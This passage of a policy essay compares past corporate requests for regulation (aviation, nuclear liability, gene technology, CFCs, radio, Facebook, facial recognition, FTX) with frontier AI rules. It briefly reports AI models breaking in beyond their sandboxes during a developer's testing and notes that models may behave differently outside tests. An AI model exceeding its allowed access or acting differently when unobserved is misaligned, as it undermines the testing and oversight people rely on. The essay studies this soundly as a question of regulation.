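| 5% | 80% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the developer would give the warning in any case, so the warning is not evidence for or against the danger. People are mistaken if they treat such warnings as proof, or if they conclude that AI must be safe because the warnings are self-serving.

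Most of the externality argument does not depend on trusting the developers. Hugging Face found the break-in on its own, and anyone can work out that a company will spend too little to prevent harm it does not pay for. Independent evaluators should check the claims that do depend on trusting developers, such as those about what unreleased models can do.

Opponents of regulation have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in young companies gain when those companies face fewer rules. His arithmetic about fixed costs is still correct.

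Suspicion about motives is most useful for deciding which clauses to read closely: those on the size threshold, who pays the evaluators, what happens to state laws, and who has to prove what before government can block a model. If a clause protects established companies, the harm to competition should count as one of the rule's costs. If reduced competition meant that the $5 billion rule in the earlier break-even example cost society another $5 billion a year in lost innovation, the rule would have to cut the chance of a disaster by twice as much to break even.

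## Comparing earlier requests: aviation, nuclear power, gene technology and CFCs

Companies in other industries asked for rules on products that can hurt outsiders before AI developers did. Aviation companies made such requests in the 1920s, reactor builders in the 1950s, and biotechnology and chemical companies in the 1980s. Enough time has passed to check whether their requests led to rules that protected the public, and how those rules affected competition.

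### Aviation and the Air Commerce Act

In the early 1920s anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane, fly it and sell rides in it, because no federal law required a licence or an inspection. Most people who died in crashes were pilots and passengers, who had accepted at least some of the risk. But a crash could also hurt people on the ground, who had not accepted it, and one reckless pilot could frighten customers away from careful companies.

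An often-quoted comparison from 1924 suggests that much of the danger of flying was avoidable. Commercial fliers had about one death for every 13,500 miles flown. The Post Office's airmail service, which hired experienced pilots and inspected its aircraft frequently, had one for every 463,000 miles. The mail pilots also flew familiar routes, so inspections do not explain the whole difference.

The early airlines faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance and hardly any airports, as Downs recounts in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's history, *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, companies with a commercial interest in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by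 the government", though Downs says this was not quite accurate.

In 1925 President Coolidge asked a board led by the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation. The board heard 99 witnesses and recommended federal inspection of aircraft and licensing of pilots, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. Congress followed most of its advice on civil flying in the *Air Commerce Act* (1926), which also gave the Secretary of Commerce a duty to foster the industry. The government would certify aircraft and investigate accidents, but it would also run lights and other navigation aids, so the companies got public investment along with the rules.

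Companies can want customers to trust government inspectors and still try to avoid the cost of inspection. Time's *AERONAUTICS* reports that when sales were weak, aircraft manufacturers asked the Commerce Department to let student pilots start lessons without a permit or a medical examination.

Flying became much safer. On scheduled domestic airlines, passenger deaths fell from about 28 per 100 million passenger-miles in 1930 to about 3 in 1940 and about 1 in 1950. US airlines now fly roughly a trillion passenger-miles a year, which would mean about 280,000 passenger deaths at the 1930 rate. The collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, was the first major crash of a US airliner since 2009.

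The Act deserves only part of the credit, because engines, radios and weather forecasts also improved. The regulator also had a conflict of interest. It both promoted and policed aviation, and it investigated crashes that its own navigation aids might have helped cause. After a 1935 airline crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, a Senate committee blamed the regulator, and in 1938 Congress moved crash investigations to a separate board.

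The safety rules raised costs for the cheapest operators but did not limit the number of airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which the established airlines had lobbied for, did limit it. EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* explains that the act put entry, routes and fares under federal control. The board that ran this system admitted no new major airline in forty years. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to offer scheduled domestic service and granted none.

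Congress ended those controls in 1978 but kept the safety rules. New airlines entered the market and average inflation-adjusted fares fell. The accident rate also kept falling, so safety had not depended on protecting established airlines from competitors.

Reassurance fits the 1926 request better than the other three explanations for why companies ask for rules. The motive was commercial, but the resulting law was binding and gave officials the power to ground aircraft. The White House accord that AI developers signed in September 2026 also offers reassurance, but it gives officials no such power.

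### Nuclear power and the limit on liability

An accident at a nuclear reactor could spread radioactive material over people many miles away. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, and General Electric raised the question of liability that same year. Francis McCune, who ran the company's atomic products division, told Congress that the damage from one accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurer. In *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker describe the negotiations that followed.

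Insurers formed pools that could offer about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had provided to any other industry. Reactor builders said this was not enough. In March 1956 Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, said it would build its reactor but not fuel it until somebody solved the insurance problem. A year later McCune told Congress that, without a law, General Electric would stop work on a plant it was building for Chicago's electricity company.

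These threats were partly a bargaining position. When the first bill failed in 1956, industry representatives privately assured the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that the delay would not hold up their reactors. Companies also kept investing, but they did so because they expected Congress to pass the bill the following year.

The stated aims of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 85-256* (1957), known as the Price-Anderson Act, were to protect the public and encourage the nuclear industry. The government would pay up to $500 million above the private insurance, and nobody would be liable for more than the two combined. A congressional aide had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted no limit because it saw no sound basis for any figure.

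A government study that year estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage. Even if all of the $560 million available had gone to property damage, it would have covered only 8% of it. Congressman Chet Holifield called the bill a substantial subsidy and had warned that it would let companies take undue risks with public safety.

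Congress has since moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry.

| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60m per plant | $500m per site |
| Payments from all large reactors after an accident | None | Up to about $158m for each of 95 reactors |
| Federal cover | $500m | None for large reactors |
| Limit on liability for one accident | $560m | $15.5bn, or $16.3bn with a surcharge |

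The 1957 limit is worth about $6.4 billion in 2025 dollars, so the limit has more than doubled in real terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that Congress would decide whether to pay for damages above the current limit, and that the government can add new reactors to the scheme until the end of 2065.

No American reactor accident has come close to the limit. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $200 billion in damage, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) in *The Price-Anderson Act*. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

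The limit is clearly a subsidy. Operators benefit from it even in years without an accident, just as a driver would benefit from government-paid car insurance even in years without a crash. The economist Anthony Heyes makes this argument in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2002). Supporters correctly reply that the Act has cost taxpayers almost nothing and that victims get paid faster than they would through ordinary lawsuits, but neither point shows that operators bear the full risk.

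The size of the subsidy is much less certain. One study estimated it at up to $33 million per reactor per year. Heyes and a co-author corrected an error in that study, which reduced the estimate to about a tenth. Heyes considers both numbers unreliable because they assume that insurers know the true risk of a disaster.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* puts the subsidy at only $600,000 per reactor per year, or less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The office describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, which works out at $15,000 a year. The $600,000 must therefore include other accidents or contain a mistake. Even if the subsidy were $6 million a year, making operators pay it would add only about 1% to the cost of the power.

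Even a small subsidy can weaken a nuclear operator's incentive to be careful, as it does for an AI developer that cannot pay for a disaster, so preventing the largest accidents depends mainly on the regulator. Operators also monitor each other, because all of them pay when one has a large accident. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Friedman hopes AI developers would do something similar under shared liability.

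The Act protected suppliers as well as operators, including large companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse, and it gave nuclear power an advantage over energy sources without a similar liability limit. Even with this advantage, the number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

Price-Anderson is the closest precedent for SB 3444, the Illinois bill on AI disasters that OpenAI supported, but it requires far more of the companies it protects. Reactor owners must buy all the insurance they can get, help pay for one another's accidents and give up most of their legal defences after a severe radioactive release. SB 3444 required little more of AI developers than published safety reports.

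### Gene technology from Asilomar to Monsanto

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

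About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. They agreed to keep a few experiments off limits and to match precautions to the danger of each of the others, for instance by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Congress considered making the rules binding on companies too, but many scientists lobbied against the bills and none passed.

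The feared epidemics did not occur. NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated, and patients were using insulin from engineered bacteria by the early 1980s. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or there may have been little danger to begin with, but in either case the pause was short and easy to reverse.

Asilomar is a limited model for pacing AI because the scientists involved had much less to lose than AI developers do. Most worked at universities, and a short delay cost them little money. NIH could also withdraw grants from researchers who broke its rules. A frontier AI developer that pauses loses sales to its competitors, and no single funder can discipline every developer.

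Commercial gene technology raised a different problem because companies wanted to release organisms outdoors. In 1984 a lawsuit by the activist Jeremy Rifkin blocked a test of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost. Monsanto, a chemical company moving into engineered crops, wanted federal approval as a way to reassure the public.

The Reagan administration published its Coordinated Framework for biotechnology in June 1986. It divided federal oversight among three existing agencies and relied on existing laws. The *New York Times* reported in 2001 that Monsanto executives had gone to the White House in late 1986 to ask Vice President George Bush for regulation. The framework had already been published by then, so that meeting cannot have produced it.

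According to the same report, Monsanto later decided it needed to get its crops to market faster, and the White House helped it again. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat most engineered foods like other foods and leave safety testing largely to the companies. Monsanto asked for oversight only while it was useful to the company, which is a good reason to watch what AI developers ask for once a law starts to delay their products.

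Engineered crops have done some harm, but not the kind people feared most. In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences found no convincing evidence that food from these crops was riskier to eat than other food. But herbicide-resistant weeds spread, partly because farmers relied so heavily on crops that tolerate herbicides.

Farmers who had avoided the technology could also lose money. In 2006 an unapproved genetically engineered rice turned up in the American harvest, and foreign buyers cut their orders. Bayer, which owned the rice, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million to settle their lawsuits. The farmers were able to get compensation because genetic tests identified the rice and Bayer could afford to pay.

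A handful of companies now dominate the market for genetically modified crops, and the approval rules probably contributed. Henry Miller, a former official at the Food and Drug Administration, has argued that large companies welcomed the rules because smaller ones could not afford to comply. An industry-funded survey in 2011 put the cost of bringing a new crop trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory testing and approvals around the world. Patents, mergers and the other $101 million in costs also favoured large companies.

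### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful in refrigerators and spray cans because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The harm would fall on people everywhere, including many who had never used these products.

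DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it opposed regulation for the next decade. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In September 1986, DuPont and an American industry group said they would support international limits on CFCs.

A year later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over populated regions, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments later agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996 and in the rest by 2010.

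A popular explanation is that DuPont had substitutes ready and wanted the law to create a market for them. Substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them without a ban. The company had also researched them in the 1970s, and some European officials suspected in 1986 that it was hiding a breakthrough.

The evidence only partly supports the explanation that DuPont was trying to get ahead of its rivals. DuPont had stopped most of its research around 1980, and in 1986 it said that substitutes were about five years away. It also asked at first for a limit on CFCs rather than a ban. As late as March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. ICI, a British competitor that had been slower to support limits, began selling the main refrigerant substitute at about the same time as DuPont.

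Fear of American regulation explains the timing better. An environmental group had sued to make the US government act, and a court-approved timetable required a decision in 1987. American companies had already lost most of their spray-can market, while European companies had kept theirs. If new American limits were likely, DuPont was better off with a treaty that also bound its foreign competitors. Substitutes made the change affordable, and the stronger evidence of March 1988 helps explain why DuPont went further than the treaty required.

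Limits could also benefit the companies still allowed to produce CFCs, because restricting supply raises the price. US officials expected these gains to run into billions of dollars. In 1989 Congress passed a tax on CFCs, starting at $1.37 a pound, which took some of the gain and gave users another reason to switch to substitutes. Lawmakers who limit the pace of AI could likewise tax any extra profit the limit gives the leading developers.

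The Montreal Protocol worked. Yearly emissions of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, fell from more than 300,000 tonnes in the late 1980s to about 50,000 in 2019. Much of what remains leaks from old equipment and insulating foam. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. Large chemical companies produced CFCs before the treaty, and similar companies made the substitutes.

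In 2018, however, scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. They used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action. Scientists could detect the cheating without having to trust a company or a government. Verifying a limit on AI would be harder because a secret training run does not release a gas that can be measured around the world.

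The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer countries pay for the change, which left most countries little reason to refuse. Companies could afford to agree too. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to their models.

### Whether AI can be regulated like aircraft

Amodei thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are the best comparison for AI at its current stage, and he wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison works well in one respect, since all of these products are valuable but can kill people when companies design them badly. But an aircraft regulator also needs to be able to measure safety.

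| | Airliner | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | A crash or a defined type of near miss | Anything from a false tip to an epidemic, with no agreed list |
| How many similar trials are there? | Millions of flights a year | Many uses, but few that resemble a catastrophe |
| Does the test match real use? | Engineers can load a wing beyond anything it should meet in the air | A model may behave differently outside the test |
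| Does the product stay the same? | Design changes need approval | Developers replace models within months, and users connect them to new tools |
| Who finds the failure? | Usually independent investigators with wreckage and flight recorders | Often the developer, using its own records |

Repetition matters most, because it lets statisticians put a limit on how often a system fails. If a system has worked n times without failing, they can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Three million flights without a crash would show that the crash rate is below one in a million, and US airlines make that many flights in about four months. The expert panel's forecast implies a yearly chance of catastrophe of roughly 0.2% if AI progresses rapidly. It would take 1,500 years without a catastrophe to show that the chance is below that.

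Aircraft engineers can assess safety without waiting for crashes. A wing must survive one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and it cannot perform better just because it is being tested. Regulators can also estimate the risk from a whole aircraft by combining the failure rates of its parts. A language model has no parts like pumps or hinges that engineers can test separately and then trust in every combination.

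Even in aviation, this system sometimes fails. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX. After one crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying. A second crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total. Amodei's proposal would also allow private organisations to test AI models under government supervision, and these organisations would need more independence than Boeing's employees had.

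Aviation is a better guide to AI's smaller failures. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July give a crude accident rate of about one in every 47,000 test runs. A regulator could improve this figure by defining what counts as a break-in, requiring every developer to report break-ins, and investigating the serious ones itself. The current figure is weak because Anthropic's search missed a case, and because tests of hacking ability are poor evidence of how often a model would break in during ordinary work.

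On catastrophic risk, today's AI has more in common with the reactors of the 1950s. In 1956 Rogers McCullough, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's safety committee, told Congress that there were no standards for judging reactors, and that avoiding accidents would take careful work and "a good deal of luck". Experts surveyed for a 1957 government study put the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor at anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. If a release caused $7 billion of damage, the expected cost per reactor would range from $70,000 a year down to $7 a year.

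Better standards took time to develop. Engineers had used boilers and other pressure vessels for well over a century before they adopted a standard American code in 1915, and they added a section for nuclear vessels only in 1963. Amodei expects that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps soon, and would then need stricter rules.

The AEC licensed reactors before it had complete standards. It examined each design separately and could let a company start building while safety questions remained open, but the company had to answer them before it could operate the plant. A government could similarly let a developer train a model on condition that it resolves specified dangers before release. Because the 2026 break-ins happened during testing, some conditions would have to apply before training finished. The government would also need to avoid the mistakes made with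 the AEC, which included keeping safety reviews secret and having the same agency promote and regulate reactors.

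## Comparing earlier requests: radio, social media, facial recognition and crypto

Companies have also asked for regulation of products that were unlikely to kill anyone. Radio broadcasters did so in the 1920s, Facebook and Microsoft in the 2010s, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. Radio matters most for the externality argument because Ronald Coase developed his criticism of Pigou while studying it.

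### How American radio fell into chaos

Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency, or on frequencies too close together, interfere with each other's programmes. A newcomer gains listeners while an established station and its audience suffer part of the harm, so interference is a negative externality.

Regular broadcasting began in the United States in November 1920. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) reports that there were 576 stations by the end of 1922. Congress had written the only licensing law in 1912, with wireless telegraphy in mind. The Commerce Department at first put nearly every station on a single frequency, so they had to take turns broadcasting.

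Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, opened about 70 radio channels in 1923 and stopped issuing licences when they filled up. But he let owners sell a station together with its frequency, and a market developed. In September 1926 AT&T sold the New York station WEAF for $1 million, of which $200,000 was for the equipment and $800,000 was for the frequency.

By then Hoover's system had collapsed. A federal court ruled in April 1926 that he had no power to assign frequencies or hours, and the acting attorney general agreed in July. Stations could now broadcast on any frequency they chose. By December about 75 new stations had started broadcasting, and about as many existing stations had changed frequency.

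The broadcasters had asked for federal control before any of this happened. In November 1925, when interference was not yet a serious problem, their new trade association proposed at a conference that licences should depend on the needs of the public, with "due consideration" for existing stations. The conference also voted down a plan to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which would have increased the available frequencies by about half.

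Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927. The act barred anyone from owning a frequency and created a commission to give free, short-term licences to stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

### Coase's case for property rights

The Supreme Court said in 1943 that government had to regulate radio because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. In "The Federal Communications Commission" (1959), Coase replied that almost everything people use is scarce. If one person grew wheat on a field while another parked cars on it, the result would be chaos, which people avoid by giving the field an owner. Government could likewise define rights to frequencies, sell them to the highest bidders and let the owners trade.

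Leo Herzel, a law student, had proposed auctions in 1951. *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue* (Medema, 2024) shows from Coase's papers that he liked the idea but doubted for years that it could deal with interference between neighbouring frequencies. He found an answer in an English court case from 1879. A confectioner's machinery shook the consulting room that a doctor had built next door, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop using the machinery. Coase supposed that stopping would cost the confectioner $100, while working elsewhere would cost the doctor $200.

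| Who wins in court | What each would pay or accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | The confectioner offers up to $100, and the doctor wants at least $200 | No deal, so the machinery stops |
| The confectioner | The doctor offers up to $200, and the confectioner wants at least $100 | The doctor pays, and the machinery stops |

The machinery stops either way and, as with the café's music, the law decides only who pays.

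Radio stations can bargain in the same way. Suppose a new station would earn $300 a night, but its signal would cost an established neighbour $500 a night in lost advertising. The neighbour could prevent the whole loss with equipment that costs $100 a night. A Pigouvian tax equal to the $500 of damage would keep the new station off the air, so $300 of earnings would be lost to save $100 on equipment. With bargaining, both stations stay on the air no matter who owns the rights. If the neighbour owns the right to a clear signal, the new station can pay for the equipment and still make a profit. If the new station owns the right to broadcast, the neighbour will buy the equipment itself.

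A regulator who knew about the equipment could get the same result with a $100 tax, but stations usually know more about their own equipment. The example also shows why Coase objected to treating one side as the cause of the harm. Interference takes two stations, and silencing either one has a cost. In the words of the earlier debate, the aim should be the most valuable use of the spectrum, which may involve some interference. Essential Scholars (2023) describes Coase's policy goal similarly.

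Economists at the University of Chicago thought Coase had made a mistake. Aaron Director, who edited the journal that published the article, argued that a confectioner who did not have to pay for vibrations would make too many sweets. Coase answered that a confectioner who could be paid to stop gives up that payment by carrying on, so the vibrations cost him money even if the law does not make him pay for them. Coase defended the argument at Director's house before about twenty sceptical colleagues, and won them over. He then wrote a longer version, "The Problem of Social Cost", in which he criticised Pigou directly.

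David Cavers, a law professor, objected that someone with a right to cause a nuisance might threaten to do so just to be paid not to. Coase partly conceded the point, acknowledging in a footnote that people may waste resources on establishing such claims.

Coase also limited his argument, writing in 1959 that the case for general regulation becomes stronger when many people suffer the harm, because bargaining may be impossible, finding the culprit may be expensive, and no single victim may have enough reason to sue. Medema thinks he added this after reading comments from his friend Duncan Black. The limit matters for AI because a frontier model might harm billions of people, who could not find and bargain with one another as a few hundred radio stations could.

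### What the broadcasters gained

Coase thought Congress had regulated radio by mistake, because nobody had seriously considered property rights, but Hazlett showed that he was wrong. In November 1926 an Illinois judge began to recognize a property right in radio frequencies by ordering a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, which had used its frequency first. In December both houses of Congress passed a resolution requiring broadcasters to give up any claim to such a right, and the Radio Act followed within three months.

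Hazlett argued that the Act was a bargain in which politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium and the leading stations gained protection from competitors. The new commission's decisions support his claim about the stations. In April 1927 it refused to widen the broadcast band, on the grounds that listeners would need new sets, although they could have kept their old sets and still heard the old stations. The commission also favoured stations with long records, good equipment and plenty of money. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933, although the Depression must account for some of the closures.

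Hazlett also suspected Hoover of letting the chaos continue. Hoover did not appeal against the 1926 ruling, and he refused to organise a voluntary truce that nearly all broadcasters wanted. This is suggestive, but an official who believed he had lost his legal powers might have done the same.

*Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) gives lawmakers more credit, finding that members of Congress repeatedly worried about a few companies buying up the stations and controlling political debate. One congressman argued that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, its opponents could start new ones, but they could not create new frequencies. The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences, which did not benefit existing owners because it left them with fewer possible buyers.

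Fear of monopoly is a good explanation for why Congress refused to sell frequencies but a poor one for keeping the band narrow, because more frequencies would have made room for more broadcasters. Congress later re-enacted the whole law after seven years of seeing how the commission used it, which Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act*, treats as further evidence of intent. But lawmakers who sincerely thought the commission was serving the public would have voted the same way.

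The United States eventually tried Coase's remedy. It held its first auction of wireless licences in July 1994 and had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion by the end of 2008, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011). Congress at first kept radio and television licences out of the auctions (Hazlett, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*). Ownership is not always the best answer. Wi-Fi, for example, works on frequencies that nobody owns, where devices follow technical rules such as power limits. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's method of comparing real alternatives supports this arrangement too.

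The Radio Act ended the chaos, so the broadcasters had asked for a rule that solved a real problem. The Act also imposed restrictions that the problem did not require.

### Facebook's call for internet rules

On March 30, 2019, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving personal data between services. He wrote in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* (2019) that companies should not make so many important decisions about speech on their own.

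Facebook asked for regulation when it badly needed to regain trust. Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, called the request a huge shift and linked it to the Cambridge Analytica scandal and Europe's new privacy law, the GDPR. In the scandal, about 270,000 people used a personality quiz that collected data on up to 87 million, most of them the users' friends. Much of the harm was external because those friends had not agreed to anything. The request also came days after a gunman in New Zealand broadcast a massacre live on Facebook (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg calls for more government regulation of internet*, 2019).

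Much of what Zuckerberg proposed would have required little change at Facebook. He wanted other countries to adopt rules like the GDPR, and *Mark Zuckerberg outlines ideas for new web regulations in WaPo op-ed* (Axios, 2019) notes that Facebook already had to follow the GDPR in Europe. He also wanted every major internet service to publish reports on harmful content, which Facebook already did. The GDPR may also have helped the largest companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers just after it took effect, and that Facebook and Google gained share among the suppliers that remained, though the overall effect faded within months.

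Facebook then spent about $17 million on lobbying in Washington in 2019 and almost $20 million in 2020. Some of its other actions show what it wanted, which the spending totals do not. Shortly before California's privacy law took effect, Facebook told advertisers that it did not need to change its tracking of people across the web, because it did not sell their data. It also funded a group that campaigned against tougher competition rules for technology companies. In 2021 Zuckerberg suggested to Congress that platforms should keep their protection from liability for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems, whereas a small rival would have had to pay for new ones, though Zuckerberg said the standard could vary with a platform's size.

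Over the next five years Congress passed no general law in any of the four areas. The European Union passed two such laws in 2022, one on harmful content and one on competition, and both put the heaviest duties on the largest platforms. Facebook's parent company, Meta, has fought European regulators over how the rules apply to it. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the GDPR, which Zuckerberg had recommended to other countries.

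The best explanation for the 2019 request is that it was meant to reassure people. It is hard to say whether the rules have reduced the harm, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

### Microsoft and facial recognition

Facial recognition can identify people who have never bought or agreed to use it. In July 2018 Microsoft, which sold the technology, asked Congress to regulate it. The company was then under pressure because critics had attacked its contract with the US immigration agency, which Microsoft said did not involve facial recognition.

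Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) argued that only a law would solve the problem, because if a few companies changed their practices, governments could keep buying from the others. AI developers now use the same argument. That December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in a speech for "a floor of responsibility that supports healthy market competition" (quoted in Strategic Study India, 2018). He also wanted the law to let independent groups test products for accuracy and bias.

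Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed such a law in March 2020. Its main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. State and local agencies must publish a report before they use facial recognition, make sure trained people review important decisions, and usually get a warrant before tracking someone with it. Companies that supply the agencies must allow independent tests. Civil liberties groups had wanted a moratorium and objected that the law would make surveillance look legitimate.

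The law put most of its duties on Microsoft's customers. Its testing rule applied to suppliers, but a company that already offered its software over the internet could easily comply. The law also did not regulate private businesses' use of facial recognition.

Three months later, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law. Amazon and IBM also pulled back, but Clearview AI and other specialist companies kept selling to the police. Microsoft had predicted this in 2018, and it supports the company's claim that restraint by a few sellers is not enough. Microsoft also said it was not selling to these departments anyway, so it had few sales to lose, which made it easier to ask for limits.

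### FTX and the crypto bill of 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, spent much of 2022 asking Congress to regulate cryptocurrency exchanges. He supported the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill that would have put trading in bitcoin and similar assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Exchanges would have had to register with the agency and keep customers' money separate from their own.

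FTX stood to gain from the bill. It already owned a small exchange that the CFTC supervised, and many in the industry expected the CFTC to be more lenient than the other main candidate to regulate crypto, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers of decentralised exchanges, which let people trade through software without a company in the middle, feared that they would also have to register and would be unable to comply. FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas and served customers abroad, so much of its business would have fallen outside the bill.

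FTX went bankrupt on November 11, 2022, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. Days after the bankruptcy, a Vox reporter asked whether his talk of good regulation had been "just PR", and he agreed it had. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

FTX's own customers, whom it had deceived, bore most of the losses, so this was fraud more than an externality. Outsiders suffered some harm when other crypto companies failed soon afterwards. The Senate bill did not pass, partly because its best-known supporter had discredited it.

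Yet the rule that Bankman-Fried insincerely supported was sensible. The small exchange that the CFTC already supervised had to keep customers' money separate, and that money was still there after the collapse. If Congress had judged the bill by its supporter's honesty, it would have mistakenly trusted FTX before the collapse and dropped a useful protection afterward.

### The eight cases beside frontier AI

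The table adds the four earlier cases of aviation, nuclear power, gene technology and CFCs. The last column uses the four explanations for why companies ask for rules: relief from a race, raising rivals' costs, pre-emption or limited liability, and reassurance.

| Case | Harm to outsiders | What companies asked for | Did the rule bind them? | Who was shut out? | Did the harm fall? | Best explanation |
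|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1925 | Interference | Federal licences | Yes, but it protected them too | New and educational stations | Yes, quickly | Raising rivals' costs |
| Aviation, 1920s | Crashes onto people below | Inspections and licences | Yes | Few until 1938, then new airlines | Yes, greatly | Reassurance |
| Nuclear power, 1950s | Radiation | A limit on liability | Yes, through separate safety rules | Nobody directly | No disaster, but the limit did not prevent one | Limited liability |
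| Gene technology, 1980s | Escaped organisms, spoiled crops | Federal approval | Yes, until it became inconvenient | Smaller companies | The worst fears never came true | Reassurance |
| CFCs, 1986 | Skin cancer from lost ozone | International limits | Yes | Few | Yes, greatly | Relief from a race |
| Facial recognition, 2018 | False matches, lost privacy | Limits on use, independent tests | Slightly | Few | Unknown | Relief from a race, at little cost |
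| Social media, 2019 | Lost privacy, harmful content | Common rules for all platforms | In Europe, often against their wishes | Perhaps small rivals | Unknown | Reassurance |
| Crypto, 2022 | Failures that spread to other firms | A federal regulator | No, the bill died | Nobody, though it threatened decentralised exchanges | No | Reassurance |
| Frontier AI, 2023–2026 | Break-ins so far, perhaps catastrophe | Tests, audits and power to block models | Partly, through state and EU laws | Too early to say | Too early to say | Relief from a race, with other motives |

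In three of the eight cases, the harm clearly fell after companies got the rules they had asked for. Even if the eight had been a random sample of all such requests, the true share followed by a clear fall in harm could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%.

These earlier requests are not a random sample, because people remember some requests better than others. Suppose that 100 industries have asked for rules and half of them were sincere. If historians remember one in ten of the sincere requests and one in two of the insincere ones, their list will contain 5 sincere cases and 25 insincere ones. A reader would conclude that 83% of such requests are insincere, when the true figure is 50%. The bias could also run the other way, since the Montreal Protocol is famous because it worked. Requests that led nowhere mostly disappear from the record.

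A fall in harm after a rule takes effect also does not prove that the rule caused it. Better engines made flying safer, and the Illinois court's decision might have ended radio interference without the Radio Act.

A few cases can still refute a claim about all cases. The CFC case shows that a rule can protect the public even when the largest producer supports it for commercial reasons. The FTX case shows that a company can ask for regulation while doing what the regulation would forbid.

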